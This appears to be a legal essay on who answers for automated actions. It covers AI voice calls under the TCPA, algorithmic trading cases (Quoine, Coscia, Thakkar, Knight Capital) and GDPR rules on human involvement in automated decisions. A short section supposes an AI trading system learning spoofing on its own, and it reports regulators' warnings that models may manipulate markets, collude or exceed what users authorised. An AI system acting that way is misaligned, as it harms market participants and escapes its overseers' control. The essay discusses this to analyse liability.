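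The refusal matters more now than it did in 2024. A good AI agent could have told Braver which company was calling and probably explained the supposed problem with the alarms. That would not help the company under the FCC's reasoning, because the test is whether a person is speaking, not whether the conversation makes sense. A company can still use an AI voice if the customer has agreed to such calls, but the company must identify itself at the start. The restrictions apply only to outgoing calls, so a customer who phones a shop and reaches an AI voice has no complaint under them.

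### People who speak through a synthetic voice

Some people who cannot speak clearly enough for the telephone use a device that reads out what they type. They choose every word, so they have more control than a soundboard operator. But no person speaks the words, so the voice is artificial under the FCC's reasoning.

NorthStar and Yodel had raised this problem in Braver's case, arguing that his reading of the Act would stop a disabled person from making sales calls with a voice generator. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma set the argument aside as too remote from the facts, and noted that the case involved a prerecorded voice, not an artificial one. That was a fair answer in 2019, but it was no longer enough after the FCC ruled on artificial voices.

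The restriction applies to more than sales calls. FCC rules already exempt non-commercial calls to home lines, but a call to a mobile phone generally requires consent, even if the caller is only trying to reach a neighbour. A neighbour seems unlikely to sue over such a call, but callers should not have to rely on that to use a telephone.

In August 2024 the FCC proposed an exemption for artificial or prerecorded voice calls made by anyone with a speech or hearing disability who uses technology, AI or not, to communicate (Federal Register, 2024). Callers would not have to prove their disability, because the FCC thought this would be burdensome and intrusive and saw no evidence of abuse. The calls could not contain advertising. For calls to mobile phones, the Act allows the exemption only if the person called is not charged. The FCC thought it unreasonable to expect callers to check this every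 time, and asked whether it could require phone companies to ensure that the person called is not charged.

The FCC also asked whether it could instead define "artificial or prerecorded voice" to exclude technology of this kind. It recognised that this would be hard to reconcile with the soundboard ruling and might create a loophole for telemarketers. If choosing the words were enough to make a voice human, Yodel's operators could claim the same treatment, though their claim would be weaker because they could choose only from a script.

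The exemption avoids this difficulty because it depends on who is calling and why. It would not cover a telemarketer with a speech disability, though the Soundboard Association had cited such workers as a reason to allow its technology.

### Weaker agency rulings and a live hello

In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a TCPA case about faxed advertisements, the Supreme Court held that trial judges must interpret the Act themselves when one private party sues another. They must give the FCC's interpretation appropriate respect, but it does not bind them. A company that uses soundboard or an AI voice can therefore ask a judge to reject the FCC's rulings of 2020 and 2024, so the law is less settled than those rulings suggest.

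It may not gain much by doing so. The judge in Braver's case based his decision on the text alone, more than a year before the FCC ruled on soundboard. It is also hard to see what "artificial voice" could mean if it does not include computer-generated speech. The argument with the best chance is probably about the timing of the recording.

In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave that argument some support in *Howard v. Republican National Committee*. During the 2020 election campaign, the committee had texted Jacob Howard a message with a video attached. The video featured Ivanka Trump, according to *What Does It Mean to Make a Voice Call* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. It played only if he pressed a button. The majority held that a text message is a "call" under the Act, but that the committee had not made or initiated this one using a prerecorded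 voice.

Backman and Taub (2026) read the decision broadly in *You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback*. They think it confines the restriction to calls that begin with a recording, because Congress wanted to spare people the nuisance of answering the phone and immediately hearing a robot. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026) describes the holding more narrowly, as concerning a video that the recipient has to play. In *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that had filed a brief in the case, accused the majority of a divided panel of inventing an exemption.

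If the broad reading is right, an operator in California could say hello in person and then play clips for the rest of the call. *Moser* had already suggested as much. A company might hire someone to greet each customer and then hand the call to an AI voice. That person would be like the clicker agent, but would speak a greeting instead of clicking. The FTC's rule is an obstacle to this plan, since it covers sales calls that deliver a prerecorded message and *Howard* did not interpret it. Yodel would have lost even under the broad reading, because all its calls opened with a recording.

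### The caller is responsible either way

In Braver's case, Yodel conceded that it had initiated the calls, and nobody disputed that it was responsible for what its operators did. Nobody argued that the recordings, or the software that played them, had made the calls. Yodel would have been just as responsible if the operators had read the script aloud. The operators' part in the calls mattered only to whether the calls counted as human speech, and so to whether Yodel had needed consent.

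NorthStar was also liable, although it made none of the illegal calls. The lenders in *Kristensen* were not liable for a marketer's texts because the marketer was not their agent. NorthStar, by contrast, had hired Yodel directly and kept control over its work. It reviewed the script, supplied the postal codes to call, told Yodel when to speed up or pause, and had it correct an error in one of the recordings. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma treated the relationship as ordinary agency between two companies. Yodel's assurance that the calls were legal did not protect NorthStar from liability.

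The Act allows $500 for each illegal call, and a judge can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. Braver's expert had identified 252,765 calls, which would have come to about $126 million at $500 each. Yodel was bankrupt by the time the case settled for $1.75 million, according to the law firm Orrick (2021), or roughly $7 for each member of the class before legal costs.

Suppose the office manager's AI agent phones a furniture salesperson's mobile to order the 40 chairs, and the salesperson has never agreed to such calls. The voice is artificial if the agent reads the order out in a synthetic voice, even if the manager typed every sentence, but it is human if she reads out sentences the agent wrote. Her firm made the call in both cases, and it owes the shop for the chairs.

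## Trading algorithms and the people who build and watch them, 2010 to 2026

A soundboard operator has a few seconds to choose each reply. A trading algorithm, a program that reads market data and places orders by rules written in advance, can buy and sell again in less than a second. That is too fast for anyone to direct it live or approve each order. The people in charge can still decide how the program will behave, set amounts it may not exceed, and watch the results with a way to stop it. The design and the limits are templates in the same sense as the manager's standing instruction, and the watching is monitoring.

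Traders who have ended up in court over their algorithms have argued about what they knew, what they intended and how careful they were, but rarely that the orders belonged to the computer.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers could trade cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. A program called the Quoter set these offers using prices from other exchanges.

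On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching change to the Quoter. The Quoter stopped receiving outside data and posting new offers for ether. Error messages that should have reported this were turned off. Over the next six days the exchange gradually ran out of offers.

B2C2, an English company, traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. The software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that the program would fail if there were too few offers, so he gave it a fallback "deep price" of 10 bitcoin for one ether, compared with a usual rate of about 0.04.

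Around midnight on 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was Boonen's deep price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the usual rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin. One of the customers, Pulsar, nominally sold around 3,000 bitcoin although it had only about 13.5.

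Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine at 6:15 under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's rules that made a filled order "irreversible".

### What B2C2 knew at midnight

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal readily found that contracts existed. A contract formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, even though no person on either side knew that it was happening or at what price. The judges drew on an English case about insurance software, which had relied on Lord Denning's analysis of the car park machine in *Thornton*.

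Quoine's main defence was that its two customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore's common law, one party's mistake about a basic term, such as the price, makes a contract void only if the other party actually knew of it. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules, a court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

The case therefore depended on what B2C2 knew at midnight, when nobody there was watching. Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting on a trading floor just before the deal, where B2C2 would have seen at once that something was wrong. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for four of the five judges, called this approach "wholly artificial". The traders had agreed to be bound by what their algorithms did within their programmed limits, and that agreement gave none of them a final chance to review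 the terms.

The majority instead worked backwards from what the program did to what its programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's software could do only what he had told it to do, so the judges asked whether he had written the deep price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that mistake.

The majority counted anything that the programmer, or "the person running the algorithm", learned before the contract was formed, even if they learned it after the program was written. This was because a trader might write an innocent program, learn a year later that another firm's system had broken, and leave the program running to profit.

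Low and Mik, two academic critics of the trial judge's decision, had objected that nobody can attribute knowledge of a future mistake to a past programmer "a la Nostradamus". The majority answered that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not its details.

Suppose the manager buying office chairs tells her AI agent to buy every $150 chair that any shop lists at under $5. She seems to have written the instruction to catch missing digits, so a shop that left out two digits would have a decent argument for getting out of the sale, although occasional clearance sales at such prices would weaken it. If she had told the agent to buy at the lowest price available and it found the same listing, she would be much safer, as long as she did not learn of the error before the order went out.

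Boonen was closer to the second case. The trial judge had found that he chose the deep price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought such a trade unlikely and had not considered in any detail what might cause one. He knew nothing about Quoine's breakdown until after the trades, and he seemed surprised in his email the next morning. The trial judge called his programming opportunistic but not sinister.

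The majority also found, more simply, that nobody was mistaken about a term of the contracts, because the customers' algorithm had bought at the best available price, as designed. The mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, with the damages still to be decided.

In March 2017 Quoine posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the warning had never become part of its contract with B2C2. An exchange can avoid this argument by properly including such a term in its rules.

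### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term in the common-law sense, but he thought equity could deal with a breakdown this serious. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Such a trader would have seen a major error at once, as Boonen did when he looked.

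Mance objected that the majority's approach ignored the circumstances in which the trades took place. That approach required proof that Boonen had known, long beforehand, that a trade at his deep price could happen only by mistake. A programmer will rarely know that if he can imagine even one strange but genuine market event that could produce such a trade. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and he saw no reason to let an obvious malfunction bind people who would never have agreed to the result.

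He also did not think that Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, because the trades would have been just as absurd if a mouse had eaten the cable to the Quoter. Equity could also protect anyone who had innocently bought the bitcoin from B2C2 before the error was discovered.

Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, since B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. The majority's rule is easier for traders to rely on, because a trader whose software makes an excellent deal overnight need not worry that a court will later find it too good to be genuine. A price 250 times the usual rate is an easy case, but a price three times the usual rate during a panic would not be. The judges' underlying disagreement was about whether people who trade through unattended software accept the risk that somebody's system will fail. The trial judge decided for B2C2 but described the question of Boonen's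 knowledge as the most troubling part of the case.

### Software that its programmer cannot predict

The majority stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input, and that it could not develop its own responses to changing conditions. The trial judge had compared it with a kitchen blender. The person whose knowledge matters for a blender is the one who puts in the ingredients and switches it on, whereas for trading software it is the programmer, who made it work as it does. The judge expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

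The majority could examine Boonen's state of mind because he had personally decided what the program would do if the exchange ran out of offers. "Deterministic" does not quite describe that condition, because an engineer can switch off the randomness in a language model so that, at least in principle, the same prompt always gets the same answer, and still have no idea how the model will answer a new prompt. Nobody at an AI developer decides in advance what a model will bid for ether when an exchange has no offers.

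A court could adapt *Quoine* by relying on the majority's reference to the person running the algorithm. It would then ask what the user knew about the system's behaviour when deploying it, and what the user learned afterwards. This test works well against a firm that has seen its AI agent exploit pricing errors and has left it running. It helps the counterparty less if the user has carefully avoided checking what the agent does, although the Singapore Court of Appeal treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge.

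Lord Mance's test needs no adapting, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have thought of the trade and does not involve the programmer. UNCITRAL's optional article 8 does not depend on the programmer's knowledge either.

Yavar Bathaee, an American lawyer, made a more general proposal in 2018 for rules that depend on intent. He suggested a sliding scale, on which courts would keep the ordinary tests for software that people supervise and understand, and relax them for software that acts autonomously or that nobody can explain. A firm could then no longer improve its legal position by supervising its software less. However, some people would be liable for results they never intended, which may be acceptable in a claim for compensation but is much harder to defend in a criminal trial.

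### Michael Coscia's decoys

American prosecutors have used the design of a trading program to prove criminal intent. Since 2010, federal law has prohibited "spoofing", or placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. A spoofer uses large orders to create a false impression of supply or demand and profits from a small, genuine order on the other side of the market.

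Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs that did this. In one round of trading in copper futures, which are contracts to buy or sell copper at a later date, his software offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at rising prices, which made copper appear to be in demand, and somebody bought his five contracts. The software immediately did the reverse, placing an order to buy five contracts at a lower price along with orders to sell 184, and the price fell. Once he had bought his five contracts back, it cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over about ten weeks in 2011, Coscia's programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million.

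Coscia argued that these orders were real because other traders could accept them and sometimes did. He also noted that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, so cancelling was not suspicious in itself. A jury convicted him of spoofing and fraud, and in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction and his three-year prison sentence.

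Jeremiah Park, who had designed the programs, gave some of the best evidence. He testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as anyone began to fill them, or once the small order was complete. Investigators had earlier asked Coscia why only the large orders had this protection, and he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

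The trading records matched the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36 percent of his small orders but only 0.08 percent of his large ones. Only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of large orders from other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, compared with 0.9 to 2.6 times for other traders.

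The judges rightly said that no single piece of this evidence necessarily proved spoofing. A trader may lawfully place an order that cancels itself if the market moves, because the trader is willing to trade in some circumstances. Coscia's large orders were different because he never wanted anyone to fill them.

Liability under the statute depends on what a trader intends when placing an order, and Coscia was not thinking about any particular order during those milliseconds. The Seventh Circuit still readily found that he intended to cancel each one. He had settled on the plan when he commissioned the software, which followed it with every order.

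### The programmer who worked for someone else

Prosecutors did not charge Park, but they charged another programmer, Jitesh Thakkar. His company, Edge Financial Technologies, had written software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. Investigators had linked Sarao's trading to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. Thakkar's software came later and played no part in the crash.

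When orders have the same price, exchanges generally fill the earliest first. Sarao wanted a "back-of-the-book" function that would keep his order last in the queue, where other traders could see it but were unlikely to fill it. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019), he paid Edge about $24,000, and prosecutors said he used the software for more than 1,000 spoofed trades. The case was the first in which the US Department of Justice prosecuted anyone other than a trader for spoofing.

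The Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar* lists one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing. The conspiracy charge required an agreement to commit the crime, but Sarao, the government's own witness, testified that he and Thakkar had never agreed to spoof the market or discussed a particular trade, and that he alone decided when to place or cancel an order. The judge acquitted Thakkar on that count before the case reached the jury.

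On the other two counts, prosecutors said Thakkar had knowingly helped Sarao spoof. Sarao was confident that Thakkar understood enough about trading to guess what the software was for. Thakkar, who was not a trader, said he had passed a customer's specifications to his employees. He had never met Sarao in person and received no share of the profits.

The jury deadlocked, with ten of the twelve jurors favouring acquittal, according to Perkins Coie. The government decided not to retry the case, as the firm noted in *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019). In Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, lawyers from another firm still advised companies that provide technical services to traders to prepare for similar charges.

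The evidence that Park understood his customer's plan was, if anything, stronger than the evidence that Thakkar did. Coscia asked Park for a decoy to pump the market, whereas Sarao asked Thakkar for orders that stayed at the back of a queue. Thakkar's prosecutors explained that Park had not known that Coscia intended anything wrong. That may be true, since a programmer can understand what a tool does without knowing that it is illegal, but it made Thakkar a strange choice for the first case.

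The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, settled its civil case against Thakkar and his company, Edge. The CFTC agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar personally, and Edge agreed to pay $72,600 (Rosen, 2020), roughly three times what it had charged for the software. The court's order, which the CFTC announced in *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020), stated that Edge had aided and abetted the spoofing. Edge consented to the order, so it is weak evidence of what a court would have decided after a trial.

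### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software went wrong as soon as the market opened, and several people watched it happen.

The cause was a piece of code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares and did not test the old code again. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software activated the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working share count.

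Knight Capital made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The trades involved 397 million shares, and the firm lost over $460 million. These figures come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router, the part of the software that sends orders to the market. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display the limit, sound an alarm or block further orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had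 no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to fix the problem while the market was open by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to make the same error.

Knight had broken the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" in place, and had not noticed that this was different from certifying compliance.

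The penalty was $12 million, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings (SEC, 2013). Knight also had to bear the much larger trading loss, because the trades were its own. The SEC did not need to show that anyone at Knight had intended the trades or known about the old code. It faulted the firm for relying on people to watch a screen when the rule required automatic limits, and for failing to require a second technician to check the installation.

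### Rules for the people behind the software

The market access rule applies to firms. Since January 2017 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers, has also required some of the people who work at brokers to register as securities traders and pass an examination. The requirement covers those with primary responsibility for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, and those who supervise or direct that work day to day. It does not cover every programmer who contributes some code. It ensures that at least one person responsible for the strategy knows the trading rules, which makes it harder for a firm to say that nobody understood both the code and the law.

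European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 deal more directly with supervision. A person chosen by senior management must authorise a new trading algorithm before the firm uses it. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk-control team must monitor it in real time, and the firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm must have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all of its unfilled orders. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order.

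An alert within five seconds would have been very useful at Knight, where the trouble lasted 45 minutes. It would do less against software as fast as Coscia's, which could finish seven rounds of trading in five seconds. The EU therefore also requires firms to apply automatic limits on the price, value and number of orders before sending them, much as the SEC does.

### Trading strategies that nobody wrote

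Suppose a firm tells an AI system only to make as much profit as possible, and the system learns that it earns more by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them. Its trading records might look exactly like Coscia's. But nobody would have asked for a decoy, so no programmer like Park could testify to such a request. Prosecutors would probably have to find somebody who noticed the pattern, understood it and let it continue.

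In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, warned that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make such periods more likely. It also thought the models could collude or manipulate a market without their human managers intending it or knowing about it.

FINRA addressed AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It listed risks including agents that act without human validation and approval, and agents that go beyond what their users intended or authorised. It advised firms to consider where a person should stay involved and how to limit and record what an agent does. The advice concerns existing duties, which apply to a broker's software whether a programmer wrote the strategy or a model learned it. If nobody intended the spoofing, a supervisor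 cannot be convicted of it, but the firm may still have broken the rules by failing to detect it.

### Designing, launching and watching

A designer answers mainly for what he or she knew and wanted. Boonen's state of mind also counted as B2C2's, but he was a director of B2C2, which used his software. It would be odd to apply the same rule to a program bought from a supplier like Edge, because the supplier's innocence could then make the buyer innocent, even if the buyer had chosen the program to exploit other people's errors. The majority's reference to the person running the algorithm offers a way to avoid this result.

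A person or firm that uses a trading program is responsible for its trades, good or bad. Coscia was responsible even though he wrote none of the code, because he had chosen the programs' purpose and used them. Knight had to pay for 4 million trades it did not want.

Watching an algorithm can increase a person's legal responsibility. If Boonen had seen the exchange running out of offers and waited for a windfall, B2C2 might well have lost the case. A watcher who sees a problem but cannot stop it is in a different position, and in Knight's case the regulator penalised the firm, not the employees at the screen. The office manager, with ten minutes to cancel an order, has far more time than they did. But she can't cancel an order while she is at lunch, whereas a limit of 50 chairs in her AI agent's settings would still stop an order for 400.

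## Form letters and decisions that a person only confirms, 2018 to 2026

Judges could find Michael Coscia's intention in the plan he had made before his software placed any orders. In 2014 an Australian tax officer used software to send a letter that, read naturally, cancelled about A$318,000 of a taxpayer's debt. The officer had not planned to cancel anything, and a court had to decide whether the tax office had made a decision.

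### A letter that its sender had not read

Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, spoke to both men in early December and noted that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered cancelling the interest.

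On 8 December Celantano typed some details into a "template bulk issue letter", one of hundreds of templates in the system. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out from another location under a deputy commissioner's name. The office agreed in the letter to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest, if Pintarich paid it by 30 January. He showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

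Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest in December 2014 and could not reverse that. All three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed with him about what the letter meant, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he needed a senior officer's approval to cancel more than A$75,000.

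### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr thought that officials can make decisions they did not mean to make. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing that it came back with the wrong terms, Kerr would have held the office to it. A court order is still a decision even if it does not say what the judges intended, although they may be able to correct it. Kerr asked whether an authorised person, doing ordinary work, had done something that the world would understand as a decision. A dog catcher who issued a tax demand, in his example, would not have made a decision, but Celantano's job was to deal with this very request.

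The majority had taken their two requirements from a refugee case about whether a tribunal could consider new arguments after its member had signed a decision. Nobody doubted that the member had reached a conclusion, so the judge who wrote the requirements was not thinking about someone like Celantano. The majority accepted that they might not fit every dispute. In a case about polo on a beach in Western Australia, a court had held that a council which gave one organiser a permit had also refused a rival who wanted the same beach on the same day, even if nobody had thought about refusing. But granting one permit necessarily ruled out the other, whereas an officer can give a taxpayer time to pay without cancelling any interest.

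The majority have a good point about the statute, which allows the office to cancel this kind of interest only if it is "satisfied" of certain things. It is hard to see how an official could be satisfied of something without thinking about it. Kerr is more convincing about the consequences. Pintarich could not have known what Celantano was thinking, and his bank had relied on the letter too. The majority expected this sort of mix-up to be rare. Kerr doubted it because people and automated systems were increasingly making decisions together, and eight years later his doubt looks well founded.

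Kerr's approach would still have allowed some mistakes to be corrected. Australian law sometimes lets an official treat a seriously flawed decision as no decision at all and decide again, but the tax office chose not to make that argument.

The majority's first requirement is also awkward for decisions that agencies never intended an officer to consider. Parliament can address this by statute. Kerr cited the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which allows a computer program's decision to count as the agency's own. Without such a provision, an applicant who receives a fully automated refusal could argue that the agency has not yet decided.

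Pintarich might have done better by arguing contract or estoppel, a rule that can stop people from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to rely on either. He did, but all three judges refused to let him add these arguments because the tax office might have brought different evidence if he had raised them earlier. The Federal Court of Australia therefore never decided whether the letter was binding as a contract.

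### The European rule on decisions "based solely" on automation

The tax office benefited from the finding that nobody had made a decision, but under European data protection law such a finding usually helps the person affected.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a benefit or an online application for credit. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the outcome. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated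 processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour.

These restrictions apply only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an organisation can avoid them by having a person take part. European regulators tried to prevent abuse of this in 2017 by requiring more than "a token review". In a 2019 post summarising the British and European guidance of the time, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, must have the "authority and competence" to go against it, and should not "routinely" apply it.

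"Routinely" is difficult to apply, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system will agree with it nearly every time. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that reviewers aren't thinking. The evidence is much stronger if they also spend very little time on each case or agree just as often when the system is wrong.

### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the European rule to drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One of its three rulings that day concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The drivers lost significant income and had no personal contact with Uber about the deactivations, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases.

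In March 2021, a lower court had mostly accepted the companies' arguments, finding a fully automated decision only in Ola's system of deductions from drivers' earnings (judgments discussed in van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). The appeal judges disagreed. According to the drivers' union ADCU, they considered Uber's human review of the deactivations little more than a symbolic act (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

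The appeal court also found that the companies made automated decisions when they allocated rides, set prices and scored drivers for likely fraud. The judges looked at Uber's pricing system as a whole rather than at single price changes, which hardly affect a driver's life. The AI Incident Database quotes them describing the system as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences".

The drivers had asked how Uber's systems worked, and the court ordered the company to disclose the factors behind its decisions and their relative weights so that drivers could challenge them. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the judges did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold relevant information. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties,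 plus €4,000 for each further day.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automated deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. According to a report carried by Euronext, Uber disputes this and says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that the fraud suspensions were usually brief. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that there is no final judicial decision.

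Companies may learn less about token review from the fine than from the 2023 ruling. If the authority is right that nobody took part, a court will not have to decide how much participation is enough.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it gave only a general explanation and withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision because the bank chose whether to lend.

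The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judges relied on the finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains.

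If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation of the formula behind her score. The bank did not have the formula, and SCHUFA, which did, would have owed her no explanation because it had not made the decision. The court closed this gap by looking at who actually determines the result. Having a bank employee sign each refusal doesn't change the analysis if the refusal nearly always follows from the score.

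One odd result is that SCHUFA's legal position depends on what its customers do. The same score could count as a decision when one bank follows it, but only as information when another bank reads the whole application. The CJEU did not define how strong "strongly" has to be. It also did not decide that SCHUFA had broken the law, since the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to determine whether a German exception applied, according to the law firm Michalsons.

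Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The article would become a list of situations in which organisations may make solely automated decisions, and a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The word "solely" would remain, so arguments about token review would continue. Rijo still gave the existing wording as the law in October 2026.

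### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The new rules, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they moved the law from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information, such as health data. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same test of human involvement.

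Parliament did not define "meaningful" in detail. The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives criteria for the person involved, who should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
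- take the relevant information into account.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Checking a sample is not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, so a right to complain afterwards does not count as human involvement in the original decision. Typing in the data does not count either, nor does designing the system, since the designer never considers a particular person's case.

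The guidance treats very simple templates differently, although that last rule seems to exclude templates. If a shop decides which payment cards to take and its system rejects the others, the shop's managers made the decision and the system only applied it. But when a lettings platform scores people on their rental history and behaviour and refuses some of them, the system itself makes the decision. President Biden's clemency orders raised a similar distinction between a category that a clerk could check against a list and one that required judgement.

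Celantano had only typed in data for the letter, which is not meaningful involvement, but the software had not evaluated anything about Pintarich either. A lawyer applying the British guidance might well conclude that neither the officer nor the software had decided to cancel the interest.

The guidance is demanding, and some organisations will probably find it cheaper to treat their decisions as automated and provide the safeguards. The regulator's own *ADM impact assessment* (ICO, 2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. EPIC, the American privacy group, complains that the guidance covers too narrow a class of decisions. A system can greatly influence people's lives and still fall outside the rules because somebody reviews its recommendations properly.

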